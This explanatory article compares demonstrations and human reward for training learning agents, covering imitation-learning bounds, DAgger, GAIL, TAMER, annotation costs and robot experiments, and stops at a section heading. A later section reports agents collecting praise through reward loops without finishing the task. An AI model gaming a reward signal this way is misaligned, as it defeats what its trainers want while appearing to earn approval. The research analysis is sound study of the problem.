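# Demonstrations and human reward: whether one can replace the other in training learning agents

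## Two ways for a person to guide a learning agent

A learning agent is a computer program, sometimes controlling a robot, that improves at a task through data or practice instead of following rules that a programmer wrote out in full. People guide such agents in two main ways. In a demonstration, a person does the task and the agent learns from the recording. With human reward, the agent makes its own attempts and a person judges them by pressing a button, giving a mark out of ten or choosing between two attempts. Roboticists have long used both, and developers of language models (programs that produce text) usually start with example answers and then use judgements. Both methods take people's time, so it matters in practice whether using more of one would let a developer use less of the other, or none.

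### The vocabulary

Research on both methods uses the same notation. The state, s, is the situation the agent is in, and the action, a, is what it does next. For a robot arm that puts cups on a shelf, the state includes the angles of its joints and the position of the cup, and one action might be to move the hand a centimetre to the left. For a language model, the state is the question plus the text so far, and the action is the next word or part of a word. The agent's policy, π(a | s), gives the probability that it takes each action in each state. A trajectory, τ = (s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, …), is the sequence of states and actions in one run of the task, and its return, R(τ), is the sum of the rewards along it. If the arm earns 1 point for shelving a cup and loses 0.1 each time it hits the furniture, a run in which it shelves one cup and hits the furniture twice has a return of 0.8.

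In reinforcement learning (RL), the agent tries actions, and training makes the ones that earn higher reward more likely. *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) writes the objective for a language model as J(θ) = E[R(τ)], the average return over trajectories τ that the model itself produces. Here θ is the model's parameters.

A demonstration is a trajectory produced by someone else's policy. The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) defines learning from demonstrations as a setting where the agent has a collection of trajectories in which an expert chose every action, and observes no reward. For example, a person can give a demonstration by guiding a robot arm to move a cup to a shelf while the robot records the movement. The simplest way to use demonstrations is imitation, or behavioural cloning, which raises the probability that the policy gives to the demonstrator's action in each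 recorded state. Training does this by minimising the average of −log π(a | s). When applied to a language model and a set of example answers, the same procedure is called supervised fine-tuning (SFT).

With human reward, the agent acts and the person reacts. Knox, Taylor and Stone, in *Understanding Human Teaching Modalities in Reinforcement Learning Environments*, describe it as a series of positive and negative numbers, h₁, h₂, …, that track the trainer's opinion of what the agent has just done. If someone watching the arm presses "good" as it lifts the cup cleanly, that press is one of these numbers. A preference is a form of human reward in which the person sees two trajectories and says which is better.

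Not all reward comes from people. Environment reward is a function r(s, a) that is part of the task itself, such as the score in a video game. Automatically checked reward comes from a program that inspects the result and typically returns 1 or 0, depending on whether, for example, code passes its tests or a mathematical answer matches the correct one. The learning algorithm treats reward the same way whatever its source. The source does matter for the question of replacement, because a program can judge a million attempts overnight, far more than a person could. Much of the recent evidence that reward can replace demonstrations involves no human judge.

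Some guidance combines features of demonstration and reward. When a person nudges a robot arm back on course mid-movement, the nudge shows a better action and also implies that the corrected movement is better than the original. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) defines a correction this way, as a change that makes a given stretch of behaviour preferable to what it was. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) separates corrections from demonstrations partly by length, since a correction covers a few steps and a demonstration often covers a whole episode.

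### What replacement could mean

A person can show an agent how to do something without making the goal clear, or convey the goal without showing how to reach it. For example, a recording of someone's drive home contains every turn of the wheel, but doesn't reveal why the driver took the coast road, which might have been for the view, to avoid a toll or out of habit. If a passenger says she prefers the coast road to the motorway even when neither has a toll, she gives some information about the goal but none about how to steer. One kind of guidance may therefore replace the other in one respect and fail in another. Even where both could bring the agent to the same performance, one may take far more of the person's time.

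On the goal, a common way to put the two on one scale is to treat each as a choice. In *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020), a demonstrator implicitly picks one trajectory out of all possible ones, whereas a person who answers a comparison picks one of two. An answer to a two-way question carries at most one bit, the amount of information that halves the possibilities, and *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020) concludes that a comparison is much less informative than a demonstration. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) seems to hold the opposite, with a proof that comparisons leave strictly less doubt about the reward than demonstrations do. The two claims measure different things. A demonstration tells the agent only that the path shown is at least as good as other paths from the same starting point,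 while comparisons can rank any two paths, bad ones included, wherever they start. The proof concerns everything that comparisons could reveal if the person made all of them, which no one has the patience to do. The claim about one bit concerns a single answer. (Working back from demonstrations to a reward, known as inverse reinforcement learning, has difficulties of its own.)

Demonstrations have the more obvious advantage in showing how to reach the goal, since they contain the actions. An agent rewarded at the end of an attempt learns whether it succeeded, but must find the successful actions by exploration, that is, by trying things whose results it does not yet know. *Provably Efficient Imitation Learning from Observation Alone* (Sun, Vemula and colleagues, 2019) shows that in tasks where the agent is penalized only at the last step, learning from an expert can need exponentially fewer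 attempts than RL alone, even when the recordings contain only what the expert observed and not its actions. Knowing which situations a competent performer passes through is apparently enough to break one long search into many short ones.

Effort is harder to measure, because it includes money, time and strain. *Balancing the Budget* (Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter, 2025) cites earlier estimates of $0.50 to $1.00 for an example answer written by a person and $0.67 for one human preference, which puts the price ratio between 2:1 and 1:1. For *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which collected preferences over language-model answers, the estimate is $0.10 to $0.70 per pair, and annotators took between 10 seconds and 5 minutes on each. With text, then, a judgement is cheaper than a demonstration, but not by orders of magnitude. With robots, the difference in physical effort can be much larger. *Asking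 Smarter Questions* (2026) compares 12 people who answered preference questions with another 12 who corrected a robot by moving its arm. Physical demand averaged 3.8 for the questions and 31.7 for moving the arm, with no evidence that the questions took more mental effort. All these figures are for one item of guidance, and they do not show how many items of each kind the agent needs.

### The equal-performance curve

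A learning agent receives an amount d of demonstration and an amount h of human reward. The equal-performance curve is the set of all pairs (d, h) that bring the agent to exactly the same level of performance, such as a robot shelving 95 cups in 100. Economists draw the same curve for labour and capital, and use its shape to judge how readily one can replace the other.

If demonstrations and reward are perfect substitutes, the curve is a straight line that reaches both axes. One demonstration always replaces the same number of judgements, and either kind alone is enough. The cheapest plan is then to collect only the kind that costs less at that rate. If they are complements, the curve bends towards the origin. The first few demonstrations save many judgements, later ones save few, and a mixture costs less than either kind alone. In the strongest case, the curve never reaches one of the axes,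 so no amount of reward makes up for having no demonstrations, or the other way round. The slope at any point is the local exchange rate, the number of judgements that one more demonstration saves there.

### A task of ten steps

A task might have 10 steps with 4 possible actions at each, and only one complete sequence that succeeds. The agent starts with no information about which of the 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 possible sequences is right.

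One demonstration settles everything. Each action shown picks one possibility out of four, which is 2 bits, and ten of them make 20 bits.

Without the demonstration, the agent learns only whether each complete attempt passed or failed. Random attempts succeed once in 1,048,576 tries on average, and an agent that never repeats a failed sequence needs about half a million. The result of the first attempt provides only about 0.00002 bits of information on average, because the agent could have guessed that it would fail. If a person judged each attempt in 10 seconds, as in the quickest Skywork annotations, about a million judgments would take roughly 121 days of nonstop work.

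Suppose instead that the person judges every step, and that the agent can take back a wrong move and try another. The right action is equally likely to be its first, second, third or fourth try, so it needs an average of (1 + 2 + 3 + 4) / 4 = 2.5 tries per step, or 25 judgements in all. At 10 seconds each, that takes a little over four minutes. The judgements give the agent the same 20 bits as the demonstration, but each judgement carries less information than a demonstrated step.

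A demonstration can also be partial. If the person shows the first k steps and the agent learns the rest from reward, the agent needs on average 4¹⁰⁻ᵏ random attempts when the person judges only at the end, and 2.5 × (10 − k) when the person judges every step.

| Steps shown | Random attempts, pass or fail at the end | Judgements, one per try |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,048,576 | 25 |
| 2 | 65,536 | 20 |
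| 5 | 1,024 | 12.5 |
| 8 | 16 | 5 |
| 10 | 1 | 0 |

Each column traces an equal-performance curve for the same task. When the person judges every try, the curve is a straight line, and one demonstrated step is worth 2.5 judgements anywhere on it. When the person gives a verdict only at the end, the curve bends as sharply as a curve for complements. The first two demonstrated steps save nearly a million attempts and the last two save 15. Without any demonstrations, the agent would need more verdicts than a person could give. The exchange rate between demonstrations and reward therefore depends on how finely the person gives reward. One way to make reward finer is to judge more often, and another is to get more information from each judgement. *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback* (2021) takes the second approach by replacing the choice between two trajectories with a nearly continuous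 scale, so the person can also show how strongly they prefer one to the other.

### Why there is no single answer in advance

The lock is kind to demonstrations in several ways, and real tasks change the terms.

The agent seldom starts from nothing. Suppose it already picks the right action nine times in ten at each step of the lock. It then succeeds in about 35 attempts out of 100, which is often enough for it to learn from pass-or-fail verdicts at the end. The essay *bits per sample* gives a general formula: a correct answer that the agent would have produced with probability p gives it −log₂ p bits of information. A demonstration therefore gives the untrained agent 20 bits, but gives the nearly competent one only about 1.5 bits, while a single pass-or-fail verdict now gives it up to 0.93 bits. The demonstration loses most of its advantage as the agent improves.

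Counting bits is also a doubtful way to compare demonstrations with reward outside a puzzle in which every action matters. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* estimates that, where an attempt runs to thousands of tokens (the word fragments of a language model), RL absorbs roughly 1,000 times less information per token than supervised learning. The reward there was automatic, based on whether a mathematical answer was correct. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), a blog essay that its writer labels speculative, accepts this estimate but argues that it settles little, because most of the bits in imitation go to predicting incidental words, while the single bit of reward concerns only success at the task. The essay concedes that the agent must already succeed occasionally, since otherwise almost no attempt earns a reward. This seems right as far as it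 goes, and it means that the value of reward depends on the agent's earlier training, which for a language model used a vast amount of human text.

If the person judging the lock is wrong one time in ten, the chance that every judgement along the way is right falls to about 8 percent, against 35 percent for a demonstrator who makes mistakes at the same rate per step. But judgements can work better than demonstrations when the person is teaching a goal. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) analyses a demonstrator who tends to settle for cautious behaviour that reveals little about what she wants. Her choice between two extreme options reveals more, and such comparisons always work better than demonstrations when only one feature of the goal is uncertain. When several features are uncertain, a comparison may test one that does not matter, and the better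 method can then depend on how reliable the person is.

Measured curves are less tidy than theoretical ones. Raghavendra and colleagues trained language models on fixed budgets of example answers and preferences. On summarisation, helpfulness and school mathematics, 5,000 items of which a quarter were demonstrations did as well as 20,000 of which three quarters were. In counts, 1,250 demonstrations with 3,750 preferences equalled 15,000 with 5,000. The larger set contained more of both, so the 15,000 extra items bought next to nothing, which neither a straight line nor a smooth bend would predict. (The preferences came from sets fixed before training, and for mathematics a language model, GPT-4o, supplied them in place of people.)

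Three positions recur in the literature. The first is that demonstrations are usually better. Knox and colleagues suspected this in 2011, when they could find few if any guidelines for choosing between the two. On this view, one demonstration is worth many judgements almost everywhere along the curve. The second is that reward is needed to go beyond the demonstrator. The survey *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) repeats the claim that pure imitation cannot outperform its demonstrations. If so, the curve for any performance above the demonstrator's never touches the demonstration axis, because no number of demonstrations is enough without reward. The third, which Knox and colleagues also defend, is that the right mix depends on the situation. On this view, the curve changes shape with the task, the agent and the teacher, so readers need to know an experiment's conditions before accepting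 its ranking of the two.

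## What an agent can learn from demonstrations alone

An agent that gets no reward lies on the demonstration axis of the equal-performance curve. Its performance depends on how many demonstrations it has, which situations they cover, and how training uses them.

### From recordings to a policy

In *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) taught a program to steer in Super Tux Kart, a racing game, on a track floating in space that the kart could fall off. A person supplied the correct steering for each image of the game, as a joystick position between −1 and 1. One lap gave about 1,000 pairs of image and joystick position. The program's policy shrank each image to 25 by 19 pixels, multiplied each colour value by a weight and added up the results to get a joystick position. Training chose the weights that minimised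 the average squared difference from the person's steering, plus a small penalty on large weights, and the program then drove alone.

When the possible actions are few, such as the buttons of a controller, the loss can be the share of recorded states in which the policy picks a different action from the demonstrator. For language models, the loss is −log π(a | s) instead. All these losses measure the policy in states the demonstrator reached, but the agent will have to act in the states its own actions lead to.

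### Why small errors compound

Suppose the policy picks the wrong action in a fraction ε of the states that the demonstrator visits, in a task of T steps where each step can cost between 0 and 1. Up to its first mistake, the agent has done exactly what the demonstrator would have done, so it is still in familiar states. The chance of a first mistake is therefore about ε at each step, and at most Tε over the whole run. After the mistake, the agent may be in a state unlike any in the recordings, for which it has had no training. At worst it gets every remaining step wrong, which costs at most T. Multiplying the two gives the classical bound,

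J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T²ε,

where π* is the demonstrator's policy and J now stands for the expected total cost, so that lower is better.

If an agent makes one error in 1,000 steps and never recovers, it loses on average 4.9 steps of a 100-step task and 18.8 steps of a 200-step task. If it recovered at once, it would lose 0.1 and 0.2 steps. Ross and colleagues point out that the bound is tight, so on some tasks the loss does grow with the square of the task's length.

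A skilled demonstrator seldom gets into trouble, so the recordings contain little about how to get out of it. In the racing game, extra laps of demonstration did not reduce the number of falls. The laps were nearly all alike and did not show the program how to recover from its own mistakes. The same gap appeared in Super Mario Bros., where the demonstrator was a planning program and not a person. The planner always jumped over obstacles from some distance away, so the data did not show what to do when pressed against one. The imitator sometimes ended up in that position and stayed there.

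Compounding errors matter more when the agent's actions have a greater effect on what it sees next. Ross and colleagues also trained a program to read handwritten words letter by letter, using its guess for one letter as a clue to the next. Plain imitation got 83.6 percent of the letters right, and a method designed to prevent compounding got 85.5 percent. An early mistake does little harm in this task because the program's guesses don't change the image of the next letter.

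### Asking the expert about the agent's own states

DAgger (Dataset Aggregation) did better. Its first round is ordinary imitation. In the second round the agent drives, and the expert labels each image it encounters with the steering he or she would have chosen. The agent then retrains on the old and new data together, and the next round starts with the new policy. In early rounds the expert may also take control part of the time, so that a poor first policy does not fill the data with situations a better one would never reach.

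The guarantee for DAgger depends on u, the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert acts from then on. If the agent takes the first few steps of a run and the expert takes the rest, giving the agent one more step changes the outcome only if its action differs from the expert's. This happens with probability ε on average and adds at most u to the total cost. It takes T such replacements to turn a run by the expert into a run by the agent, so J(π) ≤ J(π*) + uTε. Here ε is the error rate on the agent's own states, which are the ones DAgger trains on.

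If the expert can recover from any mistake within a few steps, u is a small constant and the loss grows only in proportion to T. If one wrong action can ruin the rest of the run, u can be as large as T, and the loss can again grow with the square of T. A racing game that puts a fallen kart back in the middle of the track is close to the first case. With one lap of data per round, the DAgger policy almost never fell off the track after 5 rounds and never fell off after 15. An earlier method called SMILe, which gradually mixes new policies into the expert's, still fell off about twice a lap after 20 rounds.

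DAgger has features of both demonstrations and human reward. As with reward, the person responds to what the agent does, but the response is an action, not a judgement of how good the behaviour was. Like a DAgger agent, an RL agent practises in the states its own actions lead to, so when it beats an imitator, some of the gain may come from the practice and not from the reward. DAgger is demanding for the expert, though, who has to keep naming the right action for situations the agent got itself into.

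### When the length of the task stops mattering

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, argue that plain imitation suffers less on long tasks than the classical bound suggested. They analyse how the agent's shortfall in reward depends on the number of demonstrations, n, when it is trained with the −log π(a | s) loss. Suppose that the total reward of a run lies between 0 and R however long the run is, that the agent uses the same parameters at every step, and that the demonstrator always takes the same action in the same state. The shortfall is then at most of the order of R log K / n, where K is the number of policies that training could choose from, and log K grows roughly with the number of parameters. This bound does not depend on T, the length of the run.

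If one of the K policies departs from the demonstrator somewhere in a fraction q of all runs, the chance that n demonstrations contain no such departure is (1 − q)ⁿ, which is at most e^(−qn). With enough data, training can therefore rule out every policy whose q is much larger than log K / n. The policy that remains copies the demonstrator exactly except in the runs where it departs, and it can lose at most R in each of those. The most damaging mistakes in the classical derivation are isolated ones scattered over many runs, and these take the fewest demonstrations to detect.

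The length returns when the conditions fail. For a demonstrator who always acts the same way in the same state, the shortfall grows as follows, where k is the largest number of policies available for any single step:

| | Same parameters at every step | Separate policy for each step |
|---|---|---|
| Total reward at most R | R log K / n | T R log k / n |
| Reward up to 1 at every step | T log K / n | T² log k / n |

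If the demonstrator sometimes acts differently in the same state and reward can build up at every step, quadratic growth is unavoidable in general. Foster and colleagues show that growth can still be linear under a condition much like a small u. They also prove that, without further assumptions about the set of policies, asking the expert during training cannot improve on plain imitation with this loss.

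The experiments fit the theory. A simulated walking robot and an agent for the Atari game BeamRider learned from demonstrations by other agents trained with RL. For a given number of demonstrations, the shortfall was about the same for long and short runs, and in BeamRider it was slightly smaller for long ones. Results for text generation were similar but less clear-cut.

This seems to conflict with the karts that kept falling off, but the analysis mostly assumes that the learner can represent the demonstrator's policy. A weighted sum of pixels probably cannot reproduce a person's steering. In the Mario game, the planning program had access to the game's internal state, but the imitator did not. More recordings cannot remove errors caused by the form of the policy or by missing information. Foster and colleagues think that the instability of plain imitation is likely to be real in practice,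 and that existing theory is too coarse to explain it.

### Matching the demonstrator's distribution of situations

An agent can also practise in its own states without asking the expert anything more. Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which Ho and Ermon introduced in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2016), does this by comparing where the agent and the demonstrator spend their time. In the definition that *Multi-Agent Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2018) restates, a policy's occupancy measure is

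ρ(s, a) = π(a | s) Σₜ γᵗ P(sₜ = s).

A policy's occupancy measure is how often it visits state s and takes action a there, with the discount factor γ making later visits count for less. GAIL trains the agent to match the demonstrator's occupancy measure.

Training alternates between updating a classifier and updating the policy. In each round, the agent makes some runs, and the classifier learns to output a number D(s, a) close to 1 for state-action pairs from the demonstrations and close to 0 for pairs from the agent. It does this by maximising the average of log D over the demonstration pairs plus the average of log(1 − D) over the agent's pairs. RL then updates the policy with a reward that rises with D. The best possible classifier outputs 1/2 for a pair that the agent and the demonstrator visit equally often, and 1/4 for a pair that the agent visits three times as often as the demonstrator.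 An agent that drifts to the edge of the track gets low reward there and can learn to steer away, even though no recording shows it how.

According to *Imitation Learning from Imperfect Demonstration* (2019), this procedure estimates the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a standard measure of the distance between two distributions, if the classifier has unlimited capacity. *Matching Multiple Experts* (2026) writes the whole objective as the minimum of D_JS(ρ_π, ρ_E) − λH(π), where ρ_π and ρ_E are the policy's and the expert's distributions and the entropy H(π) rewards the policy for keeping some randomness.

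Matching the demonstrations exactly is undesirable when there are few of them. In a large environment, most state-action pairs never appear in the demonstrations, and *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* notes that exact matching would make the agent avoid all of these pairs just because data is lacking. The practical method relaxes the match, but if it goes so far that only a few features of behaviour count, the agent generally does not end up acting like the expert. *Learning from Observation* (2025), a survey, adds that matching only the states does not ensure similar behaviour. For example, a car driving clockwise round a circuit and one driving anticlockwise pass through the same positions equally often.

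GAIL uses RL, but its reward comes entirely from the demonstrations, not from a human or the environment. It saves the person's time but requires a great deal of practice by the agent. It adds no information about the goal beyond what the demonstrations contain, so if the demonstrator took the coast road out of habit, an agent trained with GAIL will take it too.

### When many answers are correct

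A task may not require the agent to copy the demonstrator closely. A mathematical question can have millions of correct answers that differ only in method or wording, and the agent needs just one. Joshi, Li and colleagues (2025) build their theory on this observation in *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations*, treating a whole answer as a single action. They assume only that the rule determining which answers are correct is one of C candidates, whereas the usual analysis assumes that the demonstrator's policy comes from a limited set. Their demonstrator can choose among the correct answers in any way.

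When the demonstrator is always right, assuming a small set of possible rules for correct answers is strictly weaker than assuming a small set of possible demonstrators. Any K demonstrators yield at most K rules, because each demonstrator defines one rule, which counts as correct any answer that demonstrator might give. But a single rule with two correct answers is compatible with infinitely many demonstrators, who may mix the two in any proportion.

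Supervised fine-tuning can fail under the weaker assumption. Suppose a question has two candidate rules for which answers are correct. Under the first, y and nine other answers are correct. Under the second, which is the true rule, y and ten others are correct, and none of these ten are among the first nine. The demonstrator always answers y. A learner that expects demonstrators to pick evenly among the correct answers gives each demonstration a probability of 1/10 under the first rule and 1/11 under the second. Supervised fine-tuning maximises likelihood, so it selects the first rule, which is wrong. The learner then answers correctly one time in ten, and more demonstrations of y only strengthen its preference for the wrong rule.

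Their own method starts every candidate rule with a weight of 1. For each question, the learner totals the weights of the rules under which each possible answer is correct, and gives the answer with the largest total. It then sees the demonstration, but never finds out whether its own answer was correct. It drops every rule under which the demonstration is wrong, and doubles the weight of every rule under which the demonstration is right but the learner's answer is wrong.

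The learner chose the answer with the most weight behind it, so the rules that double weighed no more than the rules that drop out, and the total weight cannot grow. The true rule never drops out, and its weight doubles whenever the learner makes a mistake. After M mistakes it weighs 2ᴹ, which cannot exceed the starting total C. With 1,048,576 candidate rules, the learner makes at most 20 mistakes. If the learner instead took a simple majority vote among the surviving rules, its mistakes could in the worst case grow in proportion to the number of rules.

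If the demonstrator is always optimal, the number of demonstrations the learner needs grows as log C / ε, where ε is the allowed shortfall in reward, so halving ε takes twice as many demonstrations. For an arbitrary demonstrator, the number grows as log C / ε², so halving ε takes four times as many, and the learner aims only to do nearly as well as that demonstrator. Between these two cases, the rate depends on how far the demonstrator falls short of the best possible answers.

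Joshi and colleagues also consider a learner that may give several answers and gets credit for the best one. With an optimal demonstrator and k answers per question, the limit on mistakes falls from log₂ C to logₖ₊₁ C. For C = 1,048,576 rules and three answers, the limit is 10 mistakes instead of 20. If users can recognise a good answer among three, the learner therefore needs about half as many demonstrations. Users make this judgement when they use the system, and training still involves only demonstrations.

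These results are theoretical. A direct implementation would need to store a weight for every candidate rule, and the number of rules grows exponentially with the number of parameters in the model that represents them.

In the appendix, Joshi and colleagues remark that even the flawed likelihood method, given enough demonstrations, puts a probability of at least 1/κ on some correct answer for nearly every question, where κ is the largest number of correct answers that any question has under any candidate rule. They suggest that feedback on whether generated answers are good might make such a model reliable, and that the amount of feedback needed would depend on this probability. For long texts κ is enormous, so the 1/κ bound alone guarantees very little. They leave open how to set up a problem in which one could study demonstrations and feedback together, so they don't estimate how much feedback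 could replace a given number of demonstrations.

### How performance grows with more demonstrations

The theoretical rates predict steady improvement with more data, but real robots can fall well short of that prediction. Jiang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Policy Patches*, trained a vision-language-action model, a network that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements, on recordings of people operating two robot arms remotely. In the first task, each arm picks up a part, and the robot then fits a peg on one part into a socket on the other. In the second, the robot passes two bowls from one arm to the other and stacks them in a drying basket. The table gives the share of 30 trials in which the robot completed the whole task. A dash marks combinations they did not try.

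| Demonstrations | Dual-arm peg insertion | Table clearing |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0% | – |
| 100 | 0% | 20.0% |
| 150 | – | 26.7% |
| 200 | 0% | – |
| 300 | 0% | 30.0% |

Jiang and colleagues describe diminishing gains on table clearing, but these figures are too uncertain to establish a ceiling. The percentages represent 6, 8 and 9 successes, a rise of two with the first 50 extra demonstrations and one with the next 150. The ten-point difference between the first and last figures has a standard error of about 11 points, so the data are compatible with no improvement or with a fairly steady one.

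The zeros are more informative, but the policy may still have improved in ways the measured success rate doesn't capture. Zero successes in 30 trials is consistent with a true success rate of up to about 10 percent, and a robot that grasps both parts perfectly but misses the socket by a millimetre scores the same as one that drops them. The zeros do show that, with this model and way of training, six times as many demonstrations did not come close to solving the task.

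People can still teach more than this by showing. Jiang and colleagues also tried HG-DAgger, a variant of DAgger in which a person takes over while the robot is acting and the robot then trains on the corrections. With 100 demonstrations and 50 of these corrected runs, the robot succeeded in 63.3 percent of trials on both tasks. It did this without any reward, and its advantage over training on 300 ordinary demonstrations is too large to put down to chance, at least on peg insertion. The extra ordinary demonstrations seem to have failed largely because of which states they covered.

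The quality of the actions also mattered. Jiang and colleagues used RL to train small specialist controllers for the difficult phases, with a reward of 1 for completing the phase and occasional human intervention. They then fine-tuned the original model on only 10 runs in which a specialist had handled the insertion. The model succeeded in 60 percent of peg trials, where 200 additional human demonstrations had achieved nothing. This fine-tuning was pure imitation, but the specialist had acquired its skill partly through reward. In another variant, the model was trained on several actions proposed by the specialist for each situation, weighted by their estimated value. With 10 specialist runs, it reached 90 percent on peg insertion and 73.3 percent on table clearing, and with 50 runs it reached 100 and 90 percent. It also reached 100 percent on both tasks with ten specialist runs plus ten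 of the robot's own, for which the specialist proposed actions in the states the robot reached.

The robots performed far worse than the people who recorded the demonstrations, so the supposed limit at the demonstrator's level was not what held them back. On peg insertion, up to 300 human demonstrations alone do not appear to be enough to reach a 60 percent success rate, and nobody has tested whether more would be.

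## What an agent can learn from human reward alone

An agent that learns without demonstrations lies on the reward axis of the equal-performance curve. It receives a person's reactions as numbers, and its learning algorithm has to include an assumption about what those numbers mean. A press of a "good" button could be a judgment of the last action, a reward to collect as often as possible, or a sign only that the agent did better than usual. The choice of interpretation can determine whether the agent learns the task at all.

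### From a button press to a policy

In *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, Knox and Stone (2009) tested TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement) on two computer games. The trainer watches the agent on a screen and presses one key to approve or another to disapprove. The agent treats each press as a judgment of its recent actions and learns a function H(s, a) that predicts how much approval the trainer will give action a in state s.

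At each time step, the agent checks whether the trainer has pressed a key since the previous step. If so, it subtracts the approval it predicted from the approval it received and adjusts H to shrink the difference. It then computes H for every action available in the new state and takes the action with the highest value. If the trainer hasn't pressed a key, the agent leaves H unchanged, because the trainer may have looked away or may already be satisfied.

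A fast agent will have taken more actions before the trainer can react to one. In Mountain Car, where a car must rock back and forth between two hills to gain enough speed to climb one of them, the agent acts about every 0.15 seconds. TAMER assumes that each press concerns a single action between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds earlier, with every moment in between equally likely. If the press comes just as a time step ends, that step gets no credit, the one before it gets 25 percent, and the two before that get 37.5 percent each. Suppose H predicted approvals of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4 for the three credited actions. The prediction for the press is their weighted average, 0.35. If the press counts as +1, the error is 0.65, and the update raises H most for the two actions with the most credit.

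The agent always takes the action with the highest predicted approval, so the trainer can steer its exploration through feedback. When the trainer punishes a bad action often enough, that action's predicted approval falls below that of another action, and the agent tries the other one. As Knox and Stone acknowledge, the trainer can't steer the agent this way toward good actions the trainer is unaware of.

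Knox and Stone had nine people train agents to play Tetris, telling them to expect about 10 minutes of practice and 15 minutes of actual training. By the third game, the agents cleared an average of 65.89 lines per game. When Knox and Stone tried Sarsa(λ), an RL algorithm that learns from environment reward, it reached only about 30 lines after hundreds of games. Other algorithms that used environment reward eventually did far better, and the best of them cleared 586,103 lines after 3,000 games. These methods differ in more than the source of their reward, so the gap does not show how much performance is lost by relying on human reward. Most trainers stopped giving feedback by the end of the fifth game because they didn't think they could improve the agent further, so more of the same feedback would probably not have closed the gap.

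In Mountain Car, agents taught by 19 human trainers did better over the first five attempts than a Sarsa(λ) agent tuned to perform well after 20 attempts. After the first five attempts, the two did about equally well. The best five trainers' agents beat Sarsa(λ) throughout, while the worst five trainers' agents did somewhat worse than it.

### Why approval is closer to long-run value

The environment reward in Mountain Car is −1 per step until the car reaches the top. Backing up the opposite hill earns the same reward as standing still, so an RL agent needs many attempts to discover that backing up later helps the car reach the top. A trainer who understands the task can approve of backing up immediately. Her approval therefore resembles the action value Q(s, a), the return the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and acts well from then on. Knox and Stone (2010), in *Combining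 Manual Feedback with Subsequent MDP Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning*, describe human reward as rich in information but flawed, since people make mistakes, get bored and often have low standards. Environment reward carries little information, but it has no flaws because it defines what counts as good performance.

If a person's approval already reflects an action's future effects, the agent doesn't need to add up future approvals. RL usually multiplies a reward t steps ahead by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. TAMER in effect sets γ to 0, which turns the problem into ordinary supervised learning of H.

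Knox and Stone also tried eight ways of passing a learned H to an RL agent. The one that used H only to rate states, without distinguishing between actions, influenced learning the least. This suggests that people use approval mainly to rank the actions available in a given state. The feedback came from only two people, who had both been training TAMER agents and may have adapted to how those agents learn.

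### Collecting praise without finishing the task

*People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of an owner who wants her dog, Fido, to walk up a path to the house. She gives him a biscuit for every step in the right direction. If Fido takes each biscuit as a sign that the step was correct, he will reach the house. But if he wants as many biscuits as possible, he will walk up the path, go back and walk up it again, because the biscuits would stop once he went indoors.

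An ordinary RL algorithm behaves like the second Fido because it maximises the discounted sum of rewards. In *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, Knox and Stone (2014) calculate that a loop with an average reward of 0.5 per step is worth about 50 when γ is 0.99. In one of their tasks, the shortest path to the goal takes 19 steps. Even if the trainer gives a full +1 for every step, finishing is worth only about 17.4 at the same discount. When γ is 1, a loop with any positive average reward has infinite value, and no reward for reaching the goal can exceed that.

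People tend to praise more than they punish, which makes the problem more common. In data from two earlier TAMER experiments, 45 of 46 trainers gave more positive than negative reward, and the other gave equal amounts. Eight of the Tetris trainers gave mostly positive reward even though their agents could not clear ten lines a game.

Knox and Stone used the approval models of the 19 Mountain Car trainers as the reward for an RL agent. With γ at 1, all 19 models led to the worst possible performance, and with γ at 0.99, 18 of them did. The agents collected more predicted approval when they failed than when they succeeded. The original trainers had been teaching agents that considered only immediate approval, so Knox and Stone also recruited new people to train agents live in a small maze, with γ at 0, 0.7, 0.9, 0.99 or 1. Success again fell as γ rose, and 86.6 percent of trainers created at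 least one loop that gave the agent net positive reward. Some trainers adapted. When γ was 0.99 or higher, most gave more punishment than praise, and the agents that never reached the goal had the trainers who praised relatively the most.

An agent that considers only immediate approval avoids the loops, but the trainer then has to approve or correct its behaviour step by step. Knox, Stone and Breazeal (2013), in *Teaching Agents with Human Feedback*, call this micromanagement. Trained this way, the agent learns how to do the task, but not necessarily what the goal is. If something blocks the taught route, the agent has no reason to look for another.

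Another remedy is to hide the end of the task from the agent. In one version of the maze, reaching the goal sent the agent back to the start, and reward kept counting. Performance was generally high at every γ below 1. With γ at 0.99, the agent could learn where the goal was, and its behaviour worked better when the surroundings changed. But this agent could recompute the value of every square about 40 times per step. When Knox and Stone restricted the updates mostly to squares near the agent, as many practical RL algorithms do, the generous rewards caused trouble again.

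People do not seem to produce these loops because they misjudge how dogs or agents respond to rewards. Ho and colleagues showed 39 participants single steps by 24 virtual dogs, which were supposed to follow a path to a house and keep out of the garden. After each step, participants chose a response on a scale from a mild shock to a few treats. They also said which mixtures of reward and punishment a dog would enjoy on balance. Judged by their own answers, 36 of the 39 had rewarded a loop that a dog would want to repeat. In later experiments, where people trained learners that responded to their feedback, Ho and colleagues still found a strong bias towards using rewards to signal correct behaviour.

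Participants meant different things by their signals. Fifteen rewarded correct steps and punished incorrect ones, as the theory predicted. Another sixteen rewarded any step onto a path tile, even in the wrong direction. An agent that treated the second group's rewards as judgments of each action would learn that walking backwards was correct too.

### Feedback that depends on what the agent already does

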